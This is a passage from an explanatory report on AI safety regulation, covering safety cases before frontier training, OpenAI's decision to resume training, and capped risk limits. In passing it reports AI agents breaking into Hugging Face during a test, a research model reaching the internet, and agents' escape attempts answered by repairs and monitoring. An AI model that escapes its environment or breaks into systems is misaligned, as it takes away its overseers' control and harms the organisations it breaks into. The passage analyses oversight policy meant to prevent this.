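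Rules like these are most likely to fail when a developer has a very valuable model whose safeguards aren't quite good enough. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI gave up a planned release when GPT-6.1 failed its tests, but it accepted worse reporting in GPT-6.2 and resumed training before METR and Redwood had verified its repairs.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose under stated conditions. The developer has to explain why it expects no disaster, not just report that tests found no problem.

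Moving the requirement from release to training makes sense after the events of that year, because a rule about release would have come too late for two of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in research.

OpenAI's reasons for resuming training on 1 October look like a rough safety case. The company claimed that its research environments were secure enough, and cited the agents' escape attempts, the repairs and the monitoring as evidence. An independent assessor would probably have asked to check the repairs before training resumed.

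Outside judgment of risk could matter a lot. In the AI Futures Project's example, assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent, a figure that is the group's own guess.

A safety case can still act as a fixed limit on risk. If the limit never changes, assessors will approve each stronger model as soon as its safeguards bring the risk within it, much as nuclear regulators let the owners of safer reactors run them harder. A government that wanted part of every improvement to go toward lower risk could announce that the limit will fall each year. Developers would then gain nothing by hiding their progress, because the limit would fall whether or not they reported it.
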